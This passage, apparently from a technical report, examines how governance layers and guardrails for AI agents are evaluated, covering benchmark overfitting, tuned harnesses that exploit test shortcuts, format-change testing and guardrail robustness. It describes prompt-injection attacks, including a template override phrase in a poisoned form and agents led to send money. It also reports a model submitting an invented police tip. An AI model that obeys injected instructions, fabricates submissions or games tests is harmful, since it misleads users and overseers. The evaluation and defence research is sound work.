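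Zhang and Jiang tested whether the second set of attacks was harder to recognise by giving both sets to a general-purpose model, qwen-turbo, with a short prompt and no tuning. It caught 62.7% of the harmful cases on AgentHarm and 16 of 27 (59.3%) on AgentDojo, so they concluded that the attacks were about equally recognisable. They blame the fixed rules, which they had derived from patterns in AgentHarm. Those rules name tools that run scripts and read files, so they have no effect on AgentDojo's tools, which send money, send emails and update calendars.

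The qwen-turbo baseline is weaker evidence than it looks. On AgentHarm, it raised false alarms on 16% of the harmless cases, and the comparison includes no false-alarm rate for AgentDojo. On AgentDojo, it was also given a plain-language description of the attacker's goal instead of the agent's tool call. A deployed layer would not receive that description.

Nous also had no access to the user's request, and without it, a payment to a plausible stranger looks like any other payment. Adding the request as plain text did not help in a trial on 12 tasks, but the trial was too small to be conclusive. Zhang and Jiang suspect that the layer needs an explicit step that compares the request with the action.

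Two faults could produce a result like 4 out of 27. The layer may have narrow coverage, meaning that it lacks the rules or facts to deal with some kind of harm. Its good score on the harms it does cover may still be accurate. The layer may instead be overfitted, meaning that its rules depend on the items or format of a particular test, in which case even the good score is too high.

The shop's payee rule has narrow coverage, because it does nothing about stolen customer records, while the phrase rule is overfitted. Developers can tell the two faults apart by renaming and rewording, as EvoSafeHarness's Criticizer does, because only the payee rule still works afterward. The shop should keep the payee rule and write another for customer records, but it should delete the phrase rule.

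Zhang and Jiang's comparison changes both the kind of harm and the tools, so it cannot show how much poor coverage and overfitting each contributed. Both faults are probably present. The missing request is a gap in coverage, and the rules tied to AgentHarm's tool names are overfitted, so the perfect score might well fall if someone renamed the tools.

Coverage can be narrow even without tuning. In one test from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026), a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file, named "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only managers and human resources staff may see. Nothing the agent can read mentions the restriction. Five models took actions that broke policy in 54 to 59 of 60 such cases. The models lacked the facts they needed to comply. They had not overfitted to the benchmark, since it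 was new.

Wu and Gong, who work at the software company Atlassian, then built a layer that consults a map of the company's people, documents and permissions. It applies each proposed action to a copy of the map and checks whether the result breaks any of seven rules. This layer judged 93.0% of the recorded runs correctly, compared with 68.8% for a filter that looked only at content. Wu and Gong designed both the layer and the test. The map held the facts the test required, but a real company's records would have gaps.

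### Fixed rules also need testing

Many policies are too vague or context-dependent to be hard rules. Baracaldo accepts, for example, that a ban on flattering users has to rely on soft enforcement. *ActPlane* (2026) examined the instruction files for coding agents in 64 popular software projects and found that 74% of the policies depend on context that nobody can define in advance.

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) deals with this by deciding where each requirement should be handled. For an agent that buys supplies, it rates fair ranking of suppliers as hard to enforce while the agent runs, and leaves it to periodic audits, human review and the design of the ranking. Logging is easier to enforce, so every action that changes a record must leave a log of who acted, the tool used, the inputs and the result. Each control also needs an accountable owner and specified evidence.

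Even where a hard rule is possible, it may be the wrong rule. Ravindran and Deochake (2026) write in *ToolGuardian* that "determinism is not the same as correctness". Their system uses logical rules to decide whether an agent may use a tool. It judged all 20 test scenarios correctly, but so did a conventional program and a language model with full instructions. Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios alongside the rules, so the perfect score shows little more than that the code does what they intended. When they removed the conventional program's rules about combinations of actions, it allowed four harmful workflows whose steps looked acceptable individually.

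They recommend coverage tests, which check that every rule comes into play in some test case, and mutation tests, in which developers break a rule on purpose and see whether any test fails. They also want scenarios written by other people. These are all benchmarks of a kind. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, whose layer also decides by fixed rules, ran it on 60,000 generated cases, some with forged signatures or outdated evidence. Such tests can also catch rules that are too strict. Nous raised five false alarms in 150 harmless cases that Zhang and Jiang wrote themselves, and they traced them to a single fixed rule.

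### Late evidence and rare harms

Pre-release tests take place in controlled settings, so developers also need evidence of how systems behave in use. For the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) gathered views from about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. The researchers found that the field still lacks trusted standards for monitoring. One participant complained that knowledge of incidents depends heavily on news coverage.

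Evidence from use can also arrive late. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages for its developer, Anthropic, when it submitted an invented tip to a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police system had marked it as spam. The model's instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't forbid submitting forms, so a gate that enforced them exactly would probably have let the tip through.

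Incident counts can become targets as well. If an organisation paid its managers for reporting few incidents, they might leave some unrecorded. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue in Issues in Science and Technology that monitoring after release can become less reliable, like any other measure. They want overseers to examine how an organisation makes decisions and what it accepts as evidence of harm.

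Rare harms may not appear in the evidence. Zhang and Jiang ran Nous for 11 days alongside a company's existing rules, on 30,204 calls. The two systems disagreed on about 160. Nous flagged 157 calls that the existing rules allowed, and it wrongly flagged four others. Zhang, who built Nous and knew its verdicts, reviewed a sample of the 157 and judged the sampled calls to be real violations. A harmful call that both systems allowed would have counted as agreement.

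Suppose instead that a perfect reviewer had checked all 30,204 calls and found no harm. If harmful calls occur independently at rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* calls is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The reviewer could therefore say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one call in 10,000 is harmful. At that company's pace of roughly a million calls a year, that rate would still allow up to about 100 harmful calls annually.

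A benchmark can collect rare cases in one place. If one request in ten thousand to the shop is an attack, the shop would have to handle about two million requests to encounter as many attacks as its benchmark contains.

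## How much of a tuned gain is overfitting

Luck in selection is easier to calculate than the other sources of a misleading gain, and it can be large even if nobody has written a shortcut.

### The best of fifty equal versions

Suppose the shop's developers write fifty versions of the core, each of which would handle 80% of cases correctly in the long run. They run each version once on 400 cases. Chance alone moves a version's score up or down, with a standard error of

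√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02

or 2 percentage points. Most of the versions score between 78% and 82%, but the developers will notice the one at the top.

To see how high the top score tends to be, measure each version's error in standard errors and treat the errors as independent draws from a normal distribution. The chance that one draw falls below *x* is Φ(*x*), so the chance that all *k* draws do is Φ(*x*)ᵏ. Differentiating this gives the density of the largest draw, and averaging *x* over that density gives

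E(*k*) = *k* ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)ᵏ⁻¹ φ(*x*) d*x*

where φ is the normal density. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the general formula, which also covers the second-largest draw, the third and so on. For fifty draws the result is 2.25. Nobody needs a computer for this, since Harter (1961) mentions a printed table from 1938 that covers samples of up to fifty. The best of the fifty versions will therefore score about 2.25 × 2 = 4.5 points too high, or 84.5%, although none of them is better than 80%.

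On 400 cases, 4.5 points is 18 cases. The payee rule, which fixed a real fault, gained 19.

The excess grows slowly with the number of versions, averaging 3.1 points for the best of ten and 5.0 for the best of a hundred. The number of cases matters more. With fifty versions, the excess is 9 points on 100 cases and 0.9 on 10,000.

These figures assume that the versions fail on unrelated cases. Real versions of one core share most of their code and fail on many of the same cases, so they also share much of their luck, and picking the best one cannot exploit luck they all have. If every pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, the average excess is

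E(*k*) × standard error × √(1 − *ρ*)

Developers can estimate this from their logs by counting the cases where two versions get different results. If the versions are equally accurate and differ on a share *d* of *n* cases, the product of the last two factors is √(*d*/(2*n*)).

| Cases on which two versions differ, of 400 | Correlation between errors | Average excess of the best of fifty |
|---|---|---|
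| 128 | 0 | 4.5 points |
| 32 | 0.75 | 2.2 points |
| 8 | 0.94 | 1.1 points |

On a fresh set of 400 cases from the same source, the winner would score 80% on average, whatever the correlation, because the new cases weren't used to choose it. A single fresh test is also noisy, so with independent errors, the drop from the old score to the new one could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 9 points.

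Selection can still be useful. If the versions' true accuracies also varied, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best scorer would be about 6.4 points above average on the old cases and would keep about half of that lead on new ones. The developers would have found a better version but overstated how much better it was.

Scores also vary by chance between repeated runs, because language models and the machines they run on do not always behave identically. *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* (Sarkar, 2026) tested the same small model twice on the same eight financial-compliance tasks, with the same random seed. The model succeeded on two tasks in one run and one in the other, and the share of necessary escalations it made fell from 100% to 50%. A training step seemed to harm escalation in the first run but help it in the second.

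### Why heavily reused tests have often held up

Machine learning researchers have reused public test sets for years, often with less damage than one might fear. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs on which researchers had competed for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then ran existing models on the new sets. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

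A fall like this can have three causes, which add up to the whole:

- the adaptivity gap, which is the old score minus the model's true accuracy on images from the old source
- the distribution gap, which is its true accuracy on the old source minus its true accuracy on the new one
- sampling error, which is its true accuracy on the new source minus the new score

Only the adaptivity gap is overfitting from reuse. Sampling error was about 1 point at most, since the new ImageNet set had 10,000 images. To separate the other two, Recht and colleagues compared models from different years. If researchers had fit their models to the old test, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. But the ranking hardly changed, and each extra point on the old ImageNet test went with 1.1 extra points on the new one. AlexNet, one of the oldest models, lost 12.5 points,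 while the best model on the old test lost 10.7.

The new photographs were probably harder. When Recht and colleagues changed how they picked images from the same pool, average accuracy moved by 14 points, even though the photographs in every version were correctly labelled. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later found a bias in how the replication had matched difficulty. Correcting it left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point fall unexplained. Overfitting that affected all models equally could still account for some of that remainder, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge.

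Kaggle's machine-learning competitions provide a cleaner comparison. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part, used for a running leaderboard, and a private part, used to decide the winner. Because both parts come from the same source, a large gap between a submission's two scores suggests overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions, including one with more than 35,000 submissions, and found little overfitting. Even among the top submissions, it typically accounted for less than 1 point of accuracy.

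The exceptions are more relevant to a governance layer. Competitions with large gaps usually had badly split data or very small test sets. One had 90 public test cases, and another had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum, which is 25 times the size of the shop's benchmark.

These older tests may have held up partly because researchers informally follow the Ladder, as Blum and Hardt suggested. Another possible reason is that researchers tend to build similar models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found, in theory and in experiment, that similarity between image classifiers makes a test set last longer, as the correlation formula would predict.

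### What changes when an optimiser reads the transcripts

An automatic tuner for agents gets much more information from each test run than a Kaggle entrant, who gets one number back for each submission. A score on 400 cases can take 401 values, so it carries at most about 9 bits. A list of which cases passed can carry 400 bits, and the transcripts add file names, the wording of attacks and often the reason for each failure. The tuner can use these details to write a correction for a particular case.

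It also has more freedom in what it writes. A line of code can single out any test case, as the shop's file rule does, whereas a researcher who adjusts the training of an image classifier has no easy way to make it treat one test photograph differently. Similarity between models also protects less here, because such edits target the failures instead of varying at random. Choosing the best of fifty equally good versions gains about 18 cases through luck, while the phrase rule gains 30 with one edit.

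The search sets are also small. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (October 2026) used 35 questions for a mathematics benchmark and 48 tasks for a software one. The optimiser may have learned about the benchmark in its own training as well, in which case it can use facts about tasks outside the search set.

### Splitting a gain into three parts

Ding and colleagues designed Harness-Delta Attribution to find out where a gain came from. It compares four versions of a harness on the same search set: the original, the tuned version, the original with as much computation as the tuned version uses, and the tuned version with its shortcuts disabled. If the tuned harness calls its model ten times per task, the original might also run ten times and take a majority vote. An AI agent looks for the shortcuts and disables each one with the smallest possible edit, and a person reviews its decisions.

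With *S* for the score on the search set, the three components are:

*O* (overfitting) = *S*(tuned) − *S*(tuned, shortcuts disabled)

*T* (extra computation) = *S*(original, extra computation) − *S*(original)

*G* (the remainder) = *S*(tuned, shortcuts disabled) − *S*(original, extra computation)

They add up to *S*(tuned) − *S*(original), which is the whole gain.

In one result on SWE-bench Verified, tuning raised a small model's success rate by 27.1 points, or 13 of the 48 tasks. The tuned harness warned the model whenever its fix added at least 12 lines or deleted at least 8, because successful fixes in the benchmark were nearly always short. With that warning disabled, the model solved 3 fewer tasks, so *O* was 23% of the gain. With the original harness and more attempts, it solved 3 more tasks than before, so *T* was also 23%. The other 7 tasks came from changes that would help on almost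 any software project, such as telling the model when an edit had not altered any file.

Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and tuning system. Tuning produced a statistically significant gain in 21 of them. On average, 54% of the gain came from overfitting, 14% from extra computation, and the remaining 32% from neither. These shares varied widely between benchmarks. The table groups the published results for the 21 combinations.

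| Benchmark | Combinations | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulator) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (producing many varied answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

ALFWorld and LiveMath supply 13 of the 21 combinations, and both are easy to exploit. In 21 of LiveMath's 35 search questions, one option was that another option was correct but a stronger result could be proved, and this option was right every time. All three tuning systems found the pattern. Weighting the four benchmarks equally would lower the overfitting share from 54% to 44%. A developer can't assume that either figure holds for another benchmark, so it is better to ask which of the four a governance test most resembles. An attack set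 written largely from one template, like the shop's, is more like LiveMath than like a collection of real software bugs.

The most extreme case was on ALFWorld, where an agent has to find objects in a simulated house and heat, clean or move them. The harness for a model with 0.8 billion parameters grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and succeeded on every search task without calling the model. It had become an ordinary program with a table of likely locations for 47 kinds of object and a fixed procedure for each kind of task. It also succeeded on 93.3% of the held-out games, which have the same rules and vocabulary as the search tasks.

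A rule isn't suspect just because it is fixed. The payee rule is also fixed, but it comes from the shop's policy, whereas the table of likely mug locations describes only one simulator.

A governance layer that asks a guardrail model the same question five times and takes the majority verdict may well make better decisions on live traffic. The gain would be real, but every customer would wait longer and the shop would pay for five calls instead of one. Developers could have got the same gain by adding the repeated calls without tuning.

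*O* is a lower bound because the method can only disable shortcuts that the reviewers detect and can remove without breaking something else, so the remainder is an upper bound on real improvement. The remainder probably also includes luck, because the tuning system chose this version for its score on these same tasks and the paired bootstrap doesn't account for the rejected versions. In two of the SWE-bench combinations, the whole gain (only 4 tasks out of 48 in one and 6 in the other) counted as remainder, yet the tuned harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

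Results on held-out tasks are consistent with this. Excluding ALFWorld, the held-out gain was smaller than the search gain in 13 of 15 combinations, and less than half as large in 8. For one of the tuning systems, Ding and colleagues also tried a common safeguard, which is to pick the final version by its score on a separate validation set. This improved the held-out score in 10 of 16 combinations and lowered it in 6. The safeguard is worth using, since the average improvement on SWE-bench was 8.5 points, but the held-out gain was still smaller than the original search gain in 14 of the 16 combinations.

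### The Terminal-Bench study

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (July 2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues found no average improvement on new tasks. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. An automatic system tuned the harness on 45 of the tasks. Another 10 were used to choose which version to keep, and the remaining 34 were used for the final test. The success rate on those 34, averaged over three models, was 63.2% both before and after tuning. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 did not change and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

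Wang and colleagues attribute this to task-specific shortcuts and "severe overfitting". Their other results suggest a simpler explanation, that the tuning may have accomplished very little. In a separate experiment they tuned and tested on all 89 tasks, so overfitting could have raised the score, yet the success rate on a single attempt rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. With a gain of only 2 points, there was little to lose on new tasks. The final test was also small enough, at 34 tasks and two runs per model, that it could easily have missed a real improvement of a few points.

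Plain repetition is a more informative comparison, and it scored higher than tuning both with and without access to the benchmark's own tests. When the agent could check its work against those tests, running the original harness five times and keeping an attempt that passed achieved 82.0%, compared with 69.7% for the tuned harness. Without the tests, as in a live shop, letting the model choose the best of its own five attempts raised the average from 68.2% to 72.3%, while tuning gave 67.4%. Anyone who claims that tuning improved a governance layer should first show that the tuned layer beats the old one with the same computing budget.

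Tuning did help in long computer games. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with unstated rules, it raised the average score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 43.3 to 77.5 with the same number of actions. Wang and colleagues suggest that such games leave more room for improvement and give detailed feedback at every step. But the system adapted its harness to each game separately and could keep its best score, so the result doesn't show whether tuning would help on unfamiliar games.

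Not every tuner overfits on terminal tasks, either. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi compared three tuners. One of them, the GEPA prompt optimiser, filled its prompt with lessons about named test tasks. The other two made general changes, such as detecting more reliably when a command had finished. The agents were then run twice on each of the ten new tasks. The published rates imply that the agents with general changes succeeded in 14 and 13 of the 20 trials, compared with 10 for the untuned agent and 7 for the one tuned by GEPA. However, the researchers' company makes one of the two tuners that made general changes, and their leads of 3 and 4 successes over the untuned agent could be chance.

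### Ten guardrail models and 145 new prompts

The studies discussed so far concern agents' ability to complete tasks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) comes closer to governance. It tested ten publicly available guardrail models on prompts from public datasets and on 145 prompts written for the study. The best model overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

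Some of the 57-point difference may come from the new prompts being a harder kind, rather than from overfitting. A typical public prompt asks openly for malicious software. In one of the new prompts, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get into the supplier database. Nothing in the wording is harmful, and an honest supplier might ask the same question. A guardrail model that had never seen a public benchmark would probably do worse on such prompts too. Young acknowledges that the gap could reflect a difference between the two sets instead of memorisation, and that someone writing new attacks may favour styles likely to succeed.

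The two sets also differ in their mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 are harmful, while well over a third of the public ones are harmless. This puts a permissive model at a disadvantage on the new set, even if it is no worse at recognising attacks. Young's published percentages allow an estimate of accuracy on the harmful prompts alone, assuming each model handles the ten harmless new prompts as it does other harmless ones.

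| Model | All prompts, public / new | Harmful prompts only, public / new (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% / 33.8% | 91% / 30% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% / 29.7% | 33% / 25% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% / 24.8% | 22% / 19% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% / 49.7% | 50% / 49% |

For LlamaGuard-3-8B, a reported gap of 26 points shrinks to about 3. The model missed most of the old attacks too, so it did not get much worse on new ones. For Qwen3Guard-8B, the gap grows slightly, so the mix of prompts cannot explain its fall. The cause must be either overfitting or the difference in kind, and the study cannot separate them.

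The dataset's description also contains errors. Young reports 1,445 prompts, 510 of them harmless, but the five listed sources add up to 1,545, with 610 harmless. Both reported totals would be right if one source, a set of ordinary conversations, had supplied 400 prompts instead of 500. Two other sources have 500 and 200 prompts in one table but 401 and 299 in another. The table of gaps also leaves out one of the ten models. The published accuracy figures are consistent with 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts, so the mistake is probably in the description and not in the results. Repeating the study would require the actual list of prompts.

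### Matching the difficulty

To tell overfitting apart from difficulty, a tester needs new cases that are no harder than the old ones. The best example is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 arithmetic word problems that Scale AI commissioned to check scores on GSM8k, a popular public set from 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* how they made the two sets comparable.

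Working without language models, human writers received three GSM8k problems that took a given number of steps to solve and wrote new ones with the same number of steps. Other people then solved every new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 remained after this check and a further review. Because large numbers are harder for models, the researchers then removed problems until the answers in the new set were similar in size to those in GSM8k.

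They checked the match in three ways:

- People tried to pick out the one new problem in a group of five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 from the old set and 4.36 from the new one, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier.
- Two language models that could not have trained on GSM8k, because their training data was older, scored about the same on both sets.

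On new problems matched to GSM8k in difficulty, scores fell by at most about 8 points. Several model families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, but the leading models' scores fell little or not at all. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k problems word for word also tended to have larger falls, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause. The models that had overfitted could still do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower on the new problems but solved more than half of them.

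The same design would settle the question about Qwen3Guard-8B. Let *A* be its accuracy on the public harmful prompts, *B* its accuracy on new prompts of the same kind and difficulty, and *C* its accuracy on the new, harder kind. Then

*A* − *C* = (*A* − *B*) + (*B* − *C*)

where *A* − *B* measures overfitting and *B* − *C* measures difficulty. By the estimates above, *A* is 91% and *C* is 30%, but nobody has measured *B*. If it were 85%, only 6 of the 61 points would be overfitting. If it were 40%, 51 of them would be.

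A governance layer's developers would have to match old and new cases on more than the number of steps. Both sets should have the same share of attacks, the same kinds of harm and the same attack routes, and the core should have the same facts available. Matching on an imprecise measure of difficulty can introduce its own bias, as Engstrom and colleagues found with ImageNet.

Developers have one control that is usually unavailable to people who test finished models, because they can run the core as it was before tuning. Any fall in its score can only come from difficulty or chance, provided that earlier developers had not fitted it to the benchmark too. Subtracting that fall from the tuned core's fall gives an estimate of overfitting:

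overfitting ≈ (tuned, old cases − tuned, new cases) − (untuned, old cases − untuned, new cases)

Suppose someone outside the shop writes 400 matched cases in their own words, and the untuned core scores 82.5% on the old cases and 80% on the new ones, a drop of 2.5 points. With the phrase rule, it scores 90% on the old cases and 80% on the new ones. That drop is 7.5 points larger than the untuned core's, so the rule's entire 7.5-point gain on the old cases was overfitting. With the payee rule, it scores 87.25% on the old cases and 84.5% on the new ones. That drop is only 0.25 points larger than the untuned core's, so nearly all of the rule's 4.75-point gain was real.

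The estimate is reliable only if the outsider did not copy the benchmark's style. GSM1k's writers worked from examples, and people could hardly tell their problems from the originals. That similarity is useful when testing for memorised answers. But if the shop's outsider had imitated the old attacks that closely, the new ones would also have contained "before you continue, the assistant must". The phrase rule would have blocked them too, and the formula would have given an estimate of little or no overfitting.

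## Whether held-out tasks reveal dependence on a benchmark's format

Like attacks written by an outsider who imitates the old ones, an ordinary held-out set doesn't expose the phrase rule's fault, because its tasks share the benchmark's wording, file layout and tool output. Suppose the shop's developers split the 400 cases in half, with 15 of the 30 successful template attacks in each half. The phrase rule then raises the score from 82.5% to 90% on both halves, so comparing the gains doesn't reveal the fault.

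The template sentence in the held-out attacks could be replaced with other sentences that make the same demand. If the new wording fools the agent as often as the old wording did, the untuned core still scores 82.5%, but the core with the phrase rule now scores the same, so the phrase rule loses its whole gain. The payee rule would keep its gain.

The lost gain is the gain on the released format minus the gain on the changed format:

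lost gain = (tuned, released − untuned, released) − (tuned, changed − untuned, changed)

For the phrase rule, this is (90 − 82.5) − (82.5 − 82.5) = 7.5 points. The subtraction resembles the earlier one for old and new cases, except that the tasks stay the same and only their presentation changes.

### Searching for a damaging change

Someone has to think of replacing the sentence, and developers may not know that a rule depends on it. Zhu and colleagues, who drew the distinction between task-specific and benchmark-wide shortcuts, built a system called CHASE that looks for such changes automatically. It uses two coding agents. The Proposer edits the harness. The Challenger edits the protocol, meaning the way the benchmark presents its tasks, which includes file names, folders, the order of search results and the format of tool output. Each round has four steps:

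1. The Proposer reads the earlier results and writes up to three new versions of the harness. CHASE picks the version with the best score on the released format, but only from those that lose at most 5 points of gain under every format change in its archive. The original harness always qualifies.
2. The Challenger writes several format changes as executable code, each meant to destroy the new harness's gain over the original. CHASE discards invalid changes and duplicates, tries up to two of the others on a separate set of tasks, and keeps the more damaging one.
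3. CHASE freezes that change and measures the lost gain again on a third set of tasks.
4. If the loss reaches a threshold (5 or 7.5 points, depending on the benchmark), the change joins the archive and constrains every later edit.

After the last round, CHASE picks the best harness that satisfies all the constraints and scores it on sealed tasks. The Criticizer in EvoSafeHarness reads a rule and judges whether it would still hold after renaming, whereas CHASE runs the changed benchmark and measures the result.

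A format change is only informative if the task stays the same. The Challenger's word for this does not count. On the document benchmarks, code has to confirm seven things:

- The question, the requested result and the correct answer have not changed.
- The documents have the same contents, and nothing has moved from one to another.
- The agent has the same documents, tools and limits.
- The scorer gives the same verdicts on a fixed set of right and wrong answers.
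- The change affects only what the Challenger declared.
- It applies one rule to every task, without using the question or the answer.
- Running it twice gives the same result, and undoing a reversible change restores the original.

On a software benchmark, Zhu and colleagues ruled out a more compact format for tool output before the search began. That format would have fitted more source code within the size limit, so the agent would have seen different information.

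Some dependence on format is legitimate. In a multiple-choice test, an agent that writes "Answer: C" so that the scorer can read its choice has adapted properly, but one that prefers C because the correct option is often third has found a shortcut. Shuffling the options lowers only the second agent's score. Zhu and colleagues also allow a harness to rely on anything that the deployed system guarantees. If every order record in the live shop has a `payment_method` field, the core may look the field up by name but should not rely on it being fourth.

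### What CHASE found

The best-known result comes from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks. The changed format put tags around each problem description and reversed the order of the fields in the tool output. Zhu and colleagues compared CHASE with HarnessEvolve, a tuning system that screens edits for leaked task details and for lower scores on recent tasks.

| Harness | Released format | Changed format | Gain, released / changed | Lost gain |
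|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 56.19% | 57.14% | – | – |
| HarnessEvolve | 64.76% | 60.95% | 8.57 / 3.81 | 4.76 |
| CHASE | 67.62% | 67.62% | 11.43 / 10.48 | 0.95 |

HarnessEvolve lost more than half its gain, and CHASE lost almost none. But these figures come from 105 runs, five on each of 21 tasks. HarnessEvolve's loss amounts to five runs and CHASE's to one, and the differences in score between the two systems could be due to chance.

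The comparison also favours CHASE, because this format change was in its archive and CHASE had selected its harness to withstand it. HarnessEvolve had never encountered the change. The evidence for archiving it was also weak. The change had raised the harness's gain by 16 points on the ten tasks where the Challenger searched, but it lowered the gain by 16 points, from +8 to −8, on the ten confirmation tasks.

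On OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about Treasury documents, the first tuned harness gained 8.2 points on the released format but scored 5.1 points below the original harness on the changed one. On 24 fresh questions, the gain fell by 14 points when the format changed, so the dependence on format was probably real. The Challenger explained that the harness expected to find units and notes in their usual places around a table. However, the Challenger's code left the text in the same order and only moved it into a different field of the search output. When Zhu and colleagues later moved the units and notes as well, this harness's average score did not change. CHASE can therefore show a developer that a gain depends on the format without showing which rule is responsible.

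The limit on lost gain can also rule out a good harness. In the second round, one version gained 15.3 points on OfficeQA's released format and 9.2 on the changed one. Its loss of 6.1 points exceeded the limit of 5, so CHASE discarded it. The version that CHASE eventually chose gained 4.1 points on the released format and nothing on the changed one. A developer comparing gains on the changed format would have preferred the rejected version, although these figures are noisy because they come from 49 search questions with two runs each.

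On the 76 sealed questions, the chosen harness scored 68.9% and the untuned one 68.0%, a difference of two runs in 228. That lead disappeared when Zhu and colleagues reversed the columns of the tables, a change CHASE had not been exposed to. The harness met its limit on this test, as they report, but it had gained less than a point and so had very little gain to lose. On 90 questions about a separate collection of documents, HarnessEvolve scored 24.1%, the untuned harness 27.0% and CHASE 30.4%. Only CHASE's lead over HarnessEvolve was larger than chance would explain.

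The confirmation step was useful. On OfficeQA and FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, CHASE sent five format changes to confirmation. All five had reduced the gain on the Challenger's own tasks, but only two passed. One of the three that failed had reduced the gain by 6.7 points on the first set of tasks but did not reduce it on the second.

The largest experiment used Syn-Ledger, an artificial benchmark in which Zhu and colleagues planted shortcuts. Each task requires amounts from two of twelve ledger documents. In the released version, each of five features appears in seven-eighths of the needed documents: a short file name, a shallow folder, an early search rank, the needed record on the first page, and a standard table. In the neutral version, these features are unrelated to which documents are needed.

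| Harness | Released version | Neutral version | Gain, released / neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 81.9% | 15.2% | – |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.6% | 18.3% | 11.7 / 3.0 |
| CHASE | 87.2% | 38.3% | 5.3 / 23.1 |

With 208 sealed tasks, CHASE's 20-point lead on the neutral version is much larger than chance would explain. A developer choosing by the released score would have picked HarnessEvolve instead.

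But tuning cannot explain the fall in the untuned harness's score. The model probably follows the same cues on its own, by opening the first files it finds. The neutral version is also harder, because an agent may open files only six times and the needed record is more often on a later page. The lower baseline makes the lost gain harder to interpret, because a harness can gain at most 18 points over a baseline of 82% but up to 85 over one of 15%. The scores on the neutral version are easier to interpret than CHASE's "negative loss" of 17.8 points.

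Zhu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much of a gain can depend on shortcuts. Even if the archive contains the one change that removes every shortcut, their bound on the lost gain includes a margin for chance of

√(8 ln(4*m*/*α*) / *n*)

where *m* is the number of formats in the archive, *n* is the number of sealed tasks and *α*/2 is the permitted chance of error. With two formats and 95% confidence, the margin is 68 points for OfficeQA's 76 questions and over 100 for the 21 software tasks. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 14,000 tasks. The method is also expensive. On OfficeQA, CHASE used 2.4 times as many tokens as HarnessCompass did to tune a harness.

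CHASE's biggest limitation for a governance layer is that it must keep document contents the same. It could expose the file rule by renaming `vip_payouts_old.csv`, but it would miss the phrase rule because it could not reword the sentence in a poisoned returns form. Testing for dependence on a phrase requires attacks written by other people.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Another dataset can supply other people's words. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied this idea to classifiers that detect malicious prompts. Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. The prompts included direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, injected instructions and attempts to extract a password, along with ordinary emails and questions. The classifier was a linear probe, which uses learned weights to combine a language model's internal activations as the model processes a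 prompt.

Fomin measured the classifier by AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The classifier's AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, which trains on four-fifths of the prompts and tests on the remaining fifth, rotating through all five. It was 0.997 on the official test sets that some of the datasets provide. Fomin then trained the classifier on every dataset except one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUC fell to 0.912. This means that, given one prompt from each class, the classifier ranked the two in the wrong order about 4 times in 1,000 under cross-validation and about 88 times in 1,000 on unfamiliar datasets. With three other language models, the AUC fell by 0.080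 to 0.165.

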